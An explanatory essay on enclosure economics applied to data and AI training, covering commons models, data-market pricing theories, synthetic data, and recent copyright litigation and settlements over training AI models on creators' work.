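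Some historians have argued that enclosure helped laborers by creating work. J. D. Chambers pointed out in 1953 that the new farms needed people to plant hedges, dig ditches and tend more demanding crops. A man might well have found more paid work in winter while his wife lost the cow. The evidence doesn't let us estimate the net effect on a typical family confidently. Marx's claim that enclosure drove people into factories has only partial support. Heldring and colleagues find that migrants from enclosed parishes were more likely to move to industrial areas, mostly because their villages were closer to those areas, but were no more likely to work in manufacturing.

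### How output can rise while wages fall

In 1974 the American economist Martin Weitzman showed that enclosure could make a country richer and its workers poorer even if farming methods stayed the same. *A Model of Enclosures* (Baker and Conning, 2026) quotes his conclusion that labor "will always be better off with (inefficient) free access rights" than under private ownership.

Suppose 100 workers can either use a common or take outside jobs. If $L$ of them use the common, each takes home its average product, $22 - 0.1L$. Crowding lowers everyone's yield. Outside jobs pay $4 + 0.1L$, because wages there rise when fewer people compete for the work. Under open access, people move until both options pay the same:

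$$22 - 0.1L = 4 + 0.1L$$

This gives $L = 90$, and everyone earns 13. The common produces $90 \times 13 = 1{,}170$ and the ten outside workers produce 135, for a total of 1,305. (They produce slightly more than their combined wages of 130, and their employers keep the difference.)

Too many people are using the common. When $L$ people work there, its total product is $22L - 0.1L^2$, so one more worker adds only $22 - 0.2L$, which is 4 when 90 people are there. That worker takes home the average product, 13, but about 9 of it is output the other 89 would have gathered without him. He would add about 13 to total output in an outside job.

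Now a private owner fences the common and hires workers at the going wage. She stops hiring when another worker would add less than he costs:

$$22 - 0.2L = 4 + 0.1L$$

The owner therefore hires 60 people. The other 40 compete for outside jobs, which pushes the wage down to 10. The 60 workers produce 960 and receive 600, so she collects 360 in rent. Outside production rises to 480, and total production rises to 1,440.

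| Arrangement | People on the common | Income per worker | Rent | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 90 | 13.00 | 0 | 1,305 |
| Private owner | 60 | 10.00 | 360 | 1,440 |
| Joint ownership by the 100 workers | 60 | 13.60 | 360, shared equally | 1,440 |

Output rises by 135, but the workers together lose 300. The landowner gains 360, and outside employers gain 75 because labor has become cheaper. The owner could pay every worker 3 in compensation and still keep 60, but she doesn't have to. If the workers owned the common jointly, they could charge 6 for access, admit the same 60 people, and share the 360. Each worker would then have 13.60, more than under open access. So limiting use raises output, but the workers lose when the rent goes to somebody else.

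A single owner could do more damage if she realized her hiring affected wages. She would hire only 45 people, the wage would fall to 8.50, and her rent would rise to 405. Total output would still be about 1,406, well above its level under open access, so a rise in output does not prove that competition is working.

Weitzman's result depends on the common being open to everyone, and most English commons were not. Suppose the village court admits only 60 people. Each of them earns 16, the other 40 earn 10, and output is already 1,440. Enclosure then adds no output and takes 6 from each of the 60 commoners. Allen describes the open fields in a similar way, although in his account the losers were mainly tenant farmers.

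Workers can gain from enclosure if it improves farming enough. *Free Access versus Private Property in a Resource* (de Meza and Gould, 1987) identifies several cases in which everyone who loses access ends up better off, even without compensation. In Baker and Conning's model, workers who had open access gain only if enclosure multiplies productivity by more than $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is labor's share of output on enclosed land. If workers receive two-thirds of the output, productivity has to rise by more than half. The English yield estimates fall short of that, though yield per acre is only a rough guide to overall productivity. The required improvement is smaller if landlords or chiefs were already collecting fees for access, since workers then have less to lose.

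Baker and Conning also show why people might enclose too much land. An encloser who pays no compensation counts the commoners' former income as part of her profit, so she may enclose even when fencing the land costs more than it adds to output. Each enclosure can also push more people onto the remaining commons, which lowers wages and makes the next enclosure more profitable. This can lead to a wasteful race to claim land.

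Cohen and Weitzman (1975) built a similar model to defend Marx's view that enclosure was both a source of progress and a disaster for working people. Weitzman's arithmetic shows that enclosure can be both at once, but not how much of each England experienced.

### Data has no overgrazing to cure

In the worked example, the gain in output came entirely from moving 30 people off a crowded pasture. Data is nonrival, meaning one person's use doesn't leave less for others, so excluding users would not produce the same gain, and Demsetz's argument about overhunted beaver does not apply.

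Enclosing data, by letting an owner charge for access, can lower output. Suppose 100 companies could use an archive of old newspapers to train AI models. The archive is worth 1 to the company that values it least, 2 to the next, and so on up to 100. If access is free, they gain 5,050 in total. An owner who has to charge everyone the same price earns most by charging 50. Fifty-one companies pay, and the owner collects 2,550. The other 49 go without and lose the 1,225 they would have gained with free access, almost a quarter of the total.

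The usual reply is that nobody will make an archive without being paid. Lemley, in *Property, Intellectual Property, and Free Riding*, accepts that creators need some reward but denies that they need to capture all the benefits of their work. If the archive cost 500 to maintain, a price of 6 would raise 570 and exclude only five companies. Lemley therefore thinks that theories of land ownership fit intellectual property badly. A field's owner bears the loss from overgrazing it, but someone who learns from a published article usually harms no one, so there may be no harm for a property right to correct.

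Some shared resources online have lasted without owners who charge for access. *Open Access and Information Commons* (2020) points out that economic theory predicts congestion and too little investment in open commons, yet Wikipedia and many smaller projects have proved resilient. However, in April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50 percent since January 2024, largely because automated programs were collecting training data for AI. Heavy downloading leaves less server capacity for other users, even though it doesn't use up the files. A fee for heavy traffic would deal with that problem without anyone needing to own the encyclopedia's text.

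A more serious threat is that people will stop contributing. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues studied Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. In 2024 they reported that activity had fallen by about 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites where the chatbot was less available or less useful. Programmers could get answers without asking in public, so they left fewer new answers for others to read. The old answers had not been used up, so the closest equivalent in pasture would be a field that nobody reseeds. Property rights would help only if the promise of payment persuaded people to write answers they had previously given away.

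### Two readings of enclosure

The legal scholar James Boyle popularized the comparison between land and information. In 2003 he called the expansion of intellectual property a "second enclosure movement". His examples included longer copyrights, patents on genes, and the EU's database right. In his view, legislatures and courts were fencing off facts and ideas that anyone had been free to use, often with little evidence that this would lead people to create more.

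Critics of AI companies have applied the enclosure metaphor to them. They see the web as a common that millions of people built over three decades, mostly without pay, and that AI companies have converted into products they sell. The comparison describes the flow of money fairly well but is weaker on access, because copying an essay leaves the original in place. Enclosure stopped villagers from grazing their cows on the pasture, but a blogger whose posts were used to train a model can still read and republish them, and a rival company can train its own model on them.

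Access does shrink when a website starts charging for its data. Reddit, a discussion site whose users write nearly everything on it, began charging for bulk access in 2023 and later sold licenses to Google and OpenAI. The fees go to Reddit, which has a documented legal claim through its user agreement, like the landlord who received land in exchange for his tenant's grazing right. The people who made the posts valuable have a weaker claim.

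Boyle's original argument supports the opposite reading, that new data rights would themselves be the enclosure. Websites are already closing off their text without such rights. Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined the instructions that websites give to automated visitors. They reported in 2024 that, in a single year, new restrictions had covered about 5 percent of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and more than 28 percent of the text from its most important sources. These restrictions can also keep out academic researchers and archives. Publishers may be in a race like the one for land that Baker and Conning describe, since a publisher that stays open gives away what its competitors are selling.

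A new legal right over data would make such restrictions harder to evade, and might benefit companies that already had copies. English enclosure acts often left older, piecemeal enclosures alone, so landowners who had fenced early kept what they had taken. Similarly, a company that collected most of the web before the restrictions would have an advantage over a newcomer that had to buy licenses, unless the new right also covered past copying.

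The two readings disagree mainly about what people stand to lose. Boyle was concerned with the freedom to use information, which new data rights would threaten. Someone who has lost work to AI is more likely to care about who receives the income, and open access does nothing to share it. Income matters more for replacing wages, though a society could share it through taxes without creating new property rights.

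### Could the commoners get the title?

English enclosure gave most of the new property to people who already owned land. Data rights could instead go to everyone who wrote the posts or took the photographs. That would resemble joint ownership in the worked example, where workers ended up with 13.60 instead of 10. With data, however, the owners would have no efficiency gain to share, so every dollar they received would come from AI companies and, probably, those companies' customers.

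Contributors would also have to prove their claims. A stock-photo agency has contracts and records for every image, as a squire had deeds. Someone who answered questions ten years ago under a username they have since forgotten may have little proof, like the woman who gathered fuel. In the United States, the author of a US work already generally has to register it before suing for copyright infringement. If claims were expensive to establish, small contributors would face the same problem as the farmer with 20 acres, and might sell their rights early to someone with lawyers. Some people who received land titles in later reforms also lost them quickly.

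Giving title to every user of the common would still leave out some of the people who lose income. Ten workers in the example never used the common, but enclosure cut their wage from 13 to 10 because displaced commoners competed for their jobs. If only the 90 users received title and shared the rent, each user would have 14 and each of the ten others would have 10. A warehouse worker with no data to sell could be in the same position if office workers who had lost their jobs to AI applied for jobs like his and pushed down his pay.

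## Why does one person's data sell for so little?

If legislators gave everyone ownership of their data, each person's income from it would depend on what buyers would pay. Economists disagree about how well such a market would work, largely because they make different assumptions about how much one person's data overlaps with everyone else's.

### The case for individual ownership

Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, argue for giving consumers rights over their data because companies that own it share too little. Suppose a hospital trains software to recognize skin cancer from pictures of its own patients. The software would be more accurate if it learned from every hospital's patients, and since data is nonrival, sharing the pictures would not use them up. But a company that sells its data may help a competitor replace the company, so it sells very little.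 A patient does not face that risk, so she can license the same picture to twenty developers and only has to weigh the money against her privacy.

In the working-paper version, Jones and Tonetti (2019) illustrate this with a simulated economy in which every purchase creates a piece of data and data makes companies more productive. They compare different rules with what an ideal planner would choose, measuring welfare by consumption, adjusted for lost privacy.

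| Who decides | Data shared with other companies | Welfare, relative to the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal planner | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers own data | 49% | 99.5% |
| Companies own data | 13% | 92.5% |
| The law bans data sales | 0% | 39.6% |

These numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates for any real country. Still, when Jones and Tonetti varied their assumptions about privacy and competition, consumer ownership usually did better than company ownership and was never more than 0.7 percent worse.

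The result holds only if consumers cannot sell their data exclusively to one buyer. If Tesla could pay drivers to keep their records from Waymo, it would, and the hoarding would start again. Jones and Tonetti assume that the law forbids such deals or that consumers can't commit to them. They also assume that the brokers who pool data make no profit, because competitors could enter the business at almost no cost. Reddit also acts as a broker, but it keeps the fees for its users' posts.

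Jones and Tonetti's model also assumes that one company's data is useful to all the others. The CGO, a research center at Utah State University, doubts this. It cites Gabriel Nicholas and Michael Weinberg of New York University, who asked people in the technology industry how they would use exported Facebook data to build a competitor, and were told that the data was too specific to Facebook to be much use for anything else. This objection seems weaker for the text and images used to train general-purpose AI models, since most developers want much the same material. Jones and Tonetti think their model fits a single industry, such as radiology or self-driving cars, better than a whole economy.

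For someone who needs to replace a wage, a bigger problem is that the model has only one representative household, which also owns all the companies, so it doesn't show whether people without shares would gain. The household is better off because shared data makes companies more productive, not because of the data payments themselves. Companies know that customers will earn money from the data each purchase creates, and they raise prices to capture it. In the baseline example, a product with an effective cost of $100 sells for about $104.80, and the customer gets $4.80 back for her data. In *Consumers should own their data*, a summary for general readers, Jones and Tonetti likewise expect Teslas to cost more, with data fees making up the difference. And since data comes from purchases, someone who lost her job and cut her spending would also earn less from her data.

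### When other people's data gives yours away

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, are much more pessimistic about prices. In their model, a platform makes money by predicting what its users are like, and the users value their privacy. A user sells her data if the payment makes up for the privacy she loses by selling. But if people with similar tastes have already sold theirs, the platform can guess a lot about her. She has less privacy left to protect, so she accepts a lower price.

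Suppose each of two users would want $50 for their data if the other sold nothing. If the correlation between their characteristics is 0.9 and both sell, each will accept about $22. The platform then pays about $44 for both sets of data, less than the $50 it would have paid for one person's data alone.

With any number of users, the price for person $i$ is

$$p_i = v_i\,\frac{(\sigma_i^2 - I_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2 + 1 - I_i}$$

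Here $v_i$ is the value she puts on her privacy, $\sigma_i^2$ measures how hard she is to predict without any data, and $I_i$ is how much of that uncertainty other people's data has removed. If $v_i$ is $100 and $\sigma_i^2$ is 1, her price is $50 when other people's data reveals nothing about her. It drops to about $17 when their data has removed half of the uncertainty, and to 91 cents when it has removed 90 percent.

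So a low price doesn't prove that people care little about privacy. In the example with two users, the platform would buy both people's data even if they valued their privacy at up to 2.8 times what the information was worth to it. Acemoglu and colleagues show that closing a data market can make society better off when the losses from such sales outweigh the gains from other sales.

In the model, data is also a poor source of income because the platform makes take-it-or-leave-it offers that pay each seller just enough to make up for the privacy she loses by selling. Someone who doesn't mind sharing gets nothing, however much the platform earns from her data. Competition between platforms doesn't reliably solve this. It can raise prices by separating users whose data overlaps, but users then lose some of the benefits of being on the same network.

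Acemoglu and colleagues suggest sending data through a trusted mediator, who would remove whatever the data reveals about people who chose not to sell. Refusing to sell would then protect a person's privacy, and the price would cover a seller's whole loss of privacy. But the mediator would need data from everyone, including the people who refused.

### Ten people who know much the same thing

Overlap also reduces what a buyer gains from each additional seller. Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, apply this idea to people whose creative work trains AI models. They treat each work as an imperfect clue to the best answer to a user's question. A clue's precision is the inverse of the variance of its error, so a more precise clue tends to be closer to the truth. If $N$ people each provide a clue of precision $k$, and the correlation between any two people's errors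 is $r$, the total precision is

$$K = \frac{Nk}{1+(N-1)r}$$

Let $k$ be 1 and $r$ be 0.5. Ten people provide a total precision of $10/5.5 = 1.818$, and nine provide $9/5 = 1.8$, so the company would lose only 0.018 if any one of the ten left. If it pays each person that amount, it pays 0.182 in total, a tenth of the total value. The company keeps the other nine-tenths, although it would have nothing without the ten contributors.

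The share that this rule pays out is $(1-r)/(1+(N-2)r)$, which shrinks quickly as more people take part:

| Contributors | Total precision | Loss if one person leaves | Share of value paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.333 | 0.333 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.818 | 0.018 | 10% |
| 100 | 1.980 | 0.0002 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.000 | 0.000000000002 | 0.0001% |

Suppose those million people's data is worth $2 billion to the company. An equal split would give each person $2,000. Under the rule in the table, the whole group would get a total of $2,000, or a fifth of a cent each.

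Farboodi and colleagues use a different payment rule from the one in the table. In their basic model, the company buys precision by the unit, and identical creators together receive half of the value however correlated their errors are. But correlation still lowers the price per unit, which for ten creators falls from 0.5 when their errors are unrelated to 0.09 when the correlation is 0.5. The table's harsher rule fits a company that negotiates with people one at a time and can count on having everyone else's data, which is roughly the situation facing someone who has written a few hundred forum posts.

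### Full rights and a single buyer

In January, Farboodi and colleagues blamed both correlation and the AI company's market power for creators being paid too little. In the July version of the paper, Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) blame market power alone and think correlation only determines which creators lose most. By "too little," they mean less than it would take to get the socially best amount of creative effort. By that standard, a tiny payment for a redundant forum post might be efficient, so fixing the market wouldn't necessarily give its author a living.

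A single buyer can profit by paying a creator less than her work adds to its AI model. Suppose her work overlaps with nobody else's. Each unit of her effort adds 1 to the model's value, and $h$ units cost her $h^2/2$, so each additional unit costs her more than the last. More effort is worthwhile until the next unit costs 1, which happens at $h = 1$. She would supply that much if the company paid 1 per unit, but the company would then make no profit. If it offers 0.5 per unit, she supplies half a unit, and the company pays her 0.25 and keeps 0.25, the most it can earn at any price. After the cost of her effort, she is left with 0.125, compared with 0.5 at the higher price. She has the right to refuse, but in this example refusing would leave her with nothing.

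Creators who follow common trends lose less of their incentive than original creators do. In a large market of similar creators, their effort falls to about 79 percent of the ideal level, compared with 50 percent for the most original creators. Conventional work is so repetitive that even the ideal planner would ask each of these creators for only a little, and the company saves little by cutting that further. Dai and colleagues call the difference an "originality penalty." The company may still pay more per unit for original work, but that price is further below the ideal.

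The single-buyer model probably exaggerates the problem, because several AI developers now compete for data and a creator can license the same work to all of them. The basic model also gives creators no income from readers or other customers, so in it they stop working altogether if AI companies pay nothing. More buyers would not help much with the overlap among the ten contributors, though, because each buyer could still do without any one person's data.

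### One negotiator for everyone

If the ten contributors appoint one body to negotiate for them, the company risks losing all 1.818 of the value if talks fail. If the two sides split the value equally, each contributor gets 0.091, five times what she would get under the earlier rule. She gets more because the company can no longer rely on the other nine contributors' data in place of hers, even though her data is no more useful than before.

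This works only if nearly everyone joins. If five of the ten stay outside, the company can still get a precision of 1.667 from their data, just 8 percent less than from all ten. Even one outsider's data gives a precision of 1, more than half of what all ten provide together. The musicians who stopped recording in 1942 didn't have this problem, because one violinist willing to record couldn't replace an orchestra. Dai and colleagues leave open whether the law would have to make membership compulsory.

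The proposed intermediary also changes how the company pays. It sets the price for each unit of effort at the efficient level, then uses a fixed payment to divide the gains. The original creator in the example now produces value of 1 at a cost of 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to share. With equal bargaining power, each side gets 0.25. That matches what the company gained when it set the price alone and doubles the creator's earlier gain of 0.125. When there are many creators, the intermediary gives larger shares to those who contribute more to the total, so it removes the originality penalty but does not guarantee everyone a decent income.

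The January remedy was only a sketch. It included a bonus for original work, paid for by a levy on all creators' usage revenue, and the authors worried that most creators would vote to abolish it. By July they had proved that the two-part payment works, but only if the intermediary knows how original each creator is, what her effort costs and what she could earn elsewhere. They also assume that the intermediary serves its members faithfully. They have not worked out how a real organization would get this information, or how it would set prices if AI companies became the main customers for new work and left no other market for comparing prices. Such an organization would probably also need an antitrust exemption in the United States.

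### Rare expertise and fresh data

Some people's data is worth much more. An eleventh person who resembles the original ten adds 0.015 to the total precision, while one whose errors are unrelated to theirs adds 1, which is 66 times as much. A doctor who treats a rare disease, or someone who speaks a language with little writing online, might be in the second position. Under the formula from Acemoglu and colleagues, people who are hard to predict also get a higher price. But the advantage lasts only as long as the knowledge stays rare. If ten doctors with similar experience sell to the same company, they face the same problem as the original ten.

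AI companies pay for expertise. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) mentions that experts who work through Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to help train AI, are paid by the hour. By contrast, 17 of the 24 major data deals the paper lists pay intermediaries and give the original creators nothing. Experts paid by the hour are selling their labor, though, which doesn't require a new property right. Their pay also stops when the company no longer needs them.

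Selling fresh data could provide a steadier income. Laws, prices and slang change, so a company has to keep buying data to keep its model current. Dai and colleagues model this as old data losing value at a fixed rate. If a fifth of the company's data goes stale each year, it has to replace that fifth. But payment is often a lump sum with no share of later profits, as *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) points out. Fresh data can also overlap. Thousands of phones may report the same traffic jam, and a navigation company needs only some of those reports.

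AI may also make new creative work overlap more. Dai and colleagues describe a "curse of precision," in which more people use AI models in their own work as the models improve. Their work becomes more alike, so it is worth less as training data and its price falls. Original creators may then leave for better-paid work. In the researchers' theoretical model, once those creators have left, even an unlimited supply of conventional work cannot raise quality above a certain ceiling.

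This prediction assumes that the company pays everyone the same price and cares only about immediate profit. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that original creators would stay if the company could identify them and pay them more. Some evidence suggests that the company would have reason to do so. In *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) study the people who label and write training examples. They find that low pay drives good workers out, and that buyers do better over time if they pay according to how much each contribution improves the model. They tested this by training models on mathematics, medical diagnosis and physical reasoning. A company that cares about long-term profit might therefore pay its best contributors more without any new law.

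### Does synthetic data lower prices further?

Synthetic data is data that a computer generates, often with an AI model, to train or test other models. It can limit the price of human data, just as AI limits the wages of workers who compete with it. A company has no reason to pay a person more for an example than it would cost to generate an equally useful one.

The legal scholars Michal Gal and Orla Lynskey argue that synthetic data can reduce the amount of real data a company has to collect, according to *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026). A small competitor might add generated examples to a modest dataset rather than gather information from huge numbers of social media users. That would help competition but hurt users hoping to sell their data. People interviewed for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) said some AI developers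 already use synthetic data to avoid dealing with data workers, although their training and testing systems still need human input.

Synthetic data also weakens collective bargaining. Suppose the company in the earlier example could reach a precision of 1.5 without any of the ten contributors, using generated data and whatever it had already collected. If talks broke down, it would lose only 0.318. If the company and the contributors as a group split that amount equally, each contributor would get 0.016, compared with 0.091 when the company had no alternative.

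The quality of the alternative depends on the subject. Farboodi and colleagues assume that a model's output adds no new information, because it comes from what the model already learned, but that is too pessimistic for subjects where a program can check the answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model, R1-Zero, to reason by rewarding correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and programming. The model had already learned from a vast amount of human text, but this additional training didn't require worked solutions written by people. Prices for routine exercises in these subjects will therefore probably fall furthest. A program can't generate reliable data about how a new drug made a patient feel, or what tomatoes cost in a particular market this morning, unless somebody reports it.

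Synthetic data can replace new human work, but it still derives from older human work, so the original creators may deserve a share of its value. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) considers a platform that licenses songs, trains a model on them, and uses the model to generate music for training other models. If the platform pays musicians only for the first model's output, it underpays those whose songs were most useful for generating new data. The generated music can also compete with the musicians' work without another license.

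*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) concedes that cheap synthetic data might defeat efforts to trace the use of creators' work and pay them for it. But it argues that the duty to pay should extend to synthetic data, because otherwise a company could avoid paying by running human work through an intermediate model and training on the output. Enforcing this duty for a song, for example, would mean estimating how much the song contributed to the first model, then to the music that model generated, and then to the next model. *What's a Credit Worth?* warns that the errors compound at each stage.

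## What do creators own when a model learns from their work?

Writers, photographers and musicians already hold a property right in much of what they make. Copyright lets a novelist stop others from copying her book, and she can sell or license that right, but it doesn't let her stop anyone from learning from the book. An AI company that trains a model on the book both copies it and learns from it, so courts have had to decide which matters more.

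### Expression, ideas and style

Copyright covers the particular way an author expresses something and leaves the underlying facts and ideas free. A novelist owns her sentences and, to some extent, her detailed plot, but anybody may write another novel about a lighthouse keeper who finds a body. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a telephone company could not stop a competitor from copying names and numbers out of its directory, even though compiling them had taken work. (The EU's database right protects that kind of work.)

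Copyright mostly does not protect style. In 1987 a federal court in New York ruled that a poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* infringed Saul Steinberg's copyright in a magazine cover of the world as seen from Ninth Avenue. The poster reproduced details of his drawing, including particular buildings. The studio could lawfully have commissioned a different scene in the same spare, whimsical style.

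Copyright generally doesn't protect an artist's style, which mattered less when imitating an illustrator took years of practice. In September 2022, *MIT Technology Review* reported that the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy illustrator, had appeared in about 93,000 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion. A new picture in his style would not normally infringe his copyright unless it copied a particular painting. He would have a better argument that the developer infringed his copyright if it copied his paintings for training.

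To train a language model on a novel, a company obtains and stores a copy of the text, then runs it through the model while software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts the next word better. Making that copy normally requires permission. The companies argue that they copy only to extract patterns that nobody owns.

In the United States, the answer depends on whether training is fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. If training is fair use, creators have no right to refuse it or to be paid for it.

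### How American judges have ruled

Three authors sued Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate websites (Fortune, 2026). He also allowed the company to buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans, so under his ruling an AI company can train on a novel for the price of a used copy.

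Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but he was much less sympathetic to its argument. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. They argued that Llama could reproduce their text, but Meta's expert could not get it to produce more than 50 words from any of the books. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of license fees for training. Chhabria rejected this as circular, because they could lose those fees only if the law already entitled them to charge them.

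Chhabria found a third argument, market dilution, far more promising. A model that has learned from thousands of romance novels can help people flood the market with new ones, so readers buy fewer of the originals even if no new book copies an old one. The plaintiffs lost because they had offered no meaningful evidence of this. The law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) summarizes the decision as holding that training is usually not fair use, and that Meta won because the plaintiffs' lawyers argued the case poorly. But Chhabria's general remarks don't bind other judges.

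Market dilution comes closer than any other copyright theory to compensating people for lost work. But the more a court relies on it, the more copyright protects authors from competition in general, including from books that borrow only their genre and tone.

In September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training, and it ruled against the AI company. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes how ROSS built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. A contractor for ROSS turned thousands of headnotes into questions for about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a question with good and bad answers from court opinions. The district court had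 found that 2,243 headnotes were copied so closely that no reasonable juror could find otherwise, and the appeals court agreed that the copying was not fair use.

Montgomery-Reeves calls the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case," which is a reason not to draw broad conclusions from it. ROSS wanted to replace the product it had copied, and its software returned passages from existing judicial opinions rather than writing new text. A novelist who sues the developer of a general-purpose chatbot has a harder argument to make.

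The next major ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is handling the combined cases of the New York Times, the Authors Guild and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that the parties asked Stein in September to decide fair use without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders in November. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works and that OpenAI has cited a supporting brief from the US government. Copyright owners filed eight more AI lawsuits in November, according to Harfield (2026) in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*.

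### Opting out in Europe

Under a 2019 EU directive, companies may copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyze them by computer, unless the owner has reserved that use. Creators can therefore refuse, but only if they reserve the use in the right format. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court ruled against Robert Kneschke, a photographer whose picture had gone into a dataset for training image generators. The stock-photo site that displayed the picture had prohibited automated copying in its terms of use, but the court was not satisfied that software could have read that prohibition in 2021.

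European judges also disagree about whether a trained model contains copies of what it learned from. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music collecting society, because OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs almost word for word. The court treated the memorized lyrics as copies inside the model and held that the copyright exception for computer analysis did not cover them. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because it did not store them. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain.

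GEMA's victory helps creators whose work is famous enough for a model to memorize. An obscure songwriter's lyrics may appear in the training data only once or twice, and she may have no way to show that the model memorized them.

### About $3,000 a book

Anthropic never had to defend Alsup's view of training on appeal, because it settled in August 2025 for $1.5 billion. The piracy claims could have cost it far more. US law sets damages at between $750 and $150,000 per infringed work in most cases, so the total for the 482,460 books in the settlement could have been anywhere from $362 million to $72 billion.

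*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 a book, four times the usual minimum. Owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the books by April 2026, an unusually high rate. In return for the payment, they gave up legal claims over Anthropic's past copying and training. They kept any claims over what its models produce and over its conduct since August 25, 2025, and Anthropic got no license for future training.

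The settlement left out many authors. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million files, though many were duplicates. To qualify, a book needed a standard identifying number and a US copyright registration made within five years of publication. It also had to be registered before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. The court rejected requests to widen the list of eligible books. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) notes that people outside the settlement can still sue, and that some already have. They would have to pay their own lawyers. The lawyers in this case received about $101.5 million, and each named author received an extra $15,000.

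Authors and publishers share the money from the Anthropic copyright settlement. For trade and university press books, the plaintiffs' lawyers proposed an equal split between author and publisher, according to Publishers Weekly (2025), and the court approved this as a default that owners could choose. Contracts determine the split for educational books. *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026), from the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reports a first payment of about $2,203.56 per book and estimates a total of a little over $3,000. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website gave the week of November 23 as the expected date for the first payments. The only appeals concern the lawyers' fees, according to Mealey's *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026).

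An author with one qualifying novel and an equal split would therefore receive a one-time payment of roughly $1,550, little more than a week's pay for a typical full-time American worker. An author with 40 such novels would get about $62,000. These payments compensate authors for piracy, so a company that buys its books before scanning them may never have to pay anything similar.

### Seventy-three deals

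Some AI companies buy licenses, often to avoid lawsuits or to get material that isn't on the open web. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* collects 73 data deals from public sources. News accounts for 26 of them, images for 16, academic work for 15 and user posts on websites for 14. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the deals.

Only 16 of the 73 deals have a public price. Fifteen of these, worth at least $677.3 million in total, include no known share for creators. Six deals do share revenue with creators, but only one has a published sum, $2,500, so the researchers conclude that documented royalties to creators round to zero. Reddit, for instance, had signed licenses worth $203 million by early 2024 and paid none of it to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

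Creators probably received more than the documented payments. The other five revenue-sharing deals presumably paid something, and the stock-photo agency Shutterstock has had a fund for contributors since 2022. The $2,500 may also be misleading, since it matches what the publisher HarperCollins offered authors in 2024 for each book they let an AI company use for three years. If that is the source, it is a price per book, not a total. News organizations also pay salaries to many of the people who write their articles. Large companies are more likely to announce their deals, so the collection isn't a random sample and can't be used to estimate what fraction of the money creators receive. It does show that most of the large public payments went to companies that already held the rights to a great deal of material.

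### A right over style, or over learning

Existing copyright may not cover AI training, but a legislature could create a right that does. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, with Thomas Malone and Andrew Ting, has proposed a "learnright," which would let copyright owners decide whether AI companies may train on their works and at what price. Senator Marsha Blackburn has proposed a simpler way to do much the same thing. According to the Recording Academy, her bill would declare that unauthorized training is not fair use. It would also let copyright holders use subpoenas to find out which works a developer used.

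An internal Anthropic memo from 2021, made public in the *Bartz* case, considered paying contributors with a stake in the model. As RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) describes it, the memo proposed treating a trained model as something like a company, with the people whose data trained it holding shares in proportion to what they contributed. The memo's unnamed author called this "a sort of 'guaranteed basic capital' for the machine age" and hoped that companies would begin voluntarily and that the shares would eventually become a legal right. No AI company has adopted the plan.

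Other proposals concern a model's output. In 2023 the software company Adobe suggested a federal right against people who use AI to impersonate an artist's work for commercial gain. It would apply only to intentional imitation. In 2024 the US Copyright Office advised Congress against protecting style, partly because artists have always built on one another's styles.

Suppose an illustrator studies under a teacher for three years and then paints in a very similar style. If the teacher owned that style, she could stop him from working, and her own teacher could perhaps stop her. A right over learning avoids this problem if it applies only to machines, but its supporters then have to explain why developers should pay for a model to learn from work that people may learn from for free.

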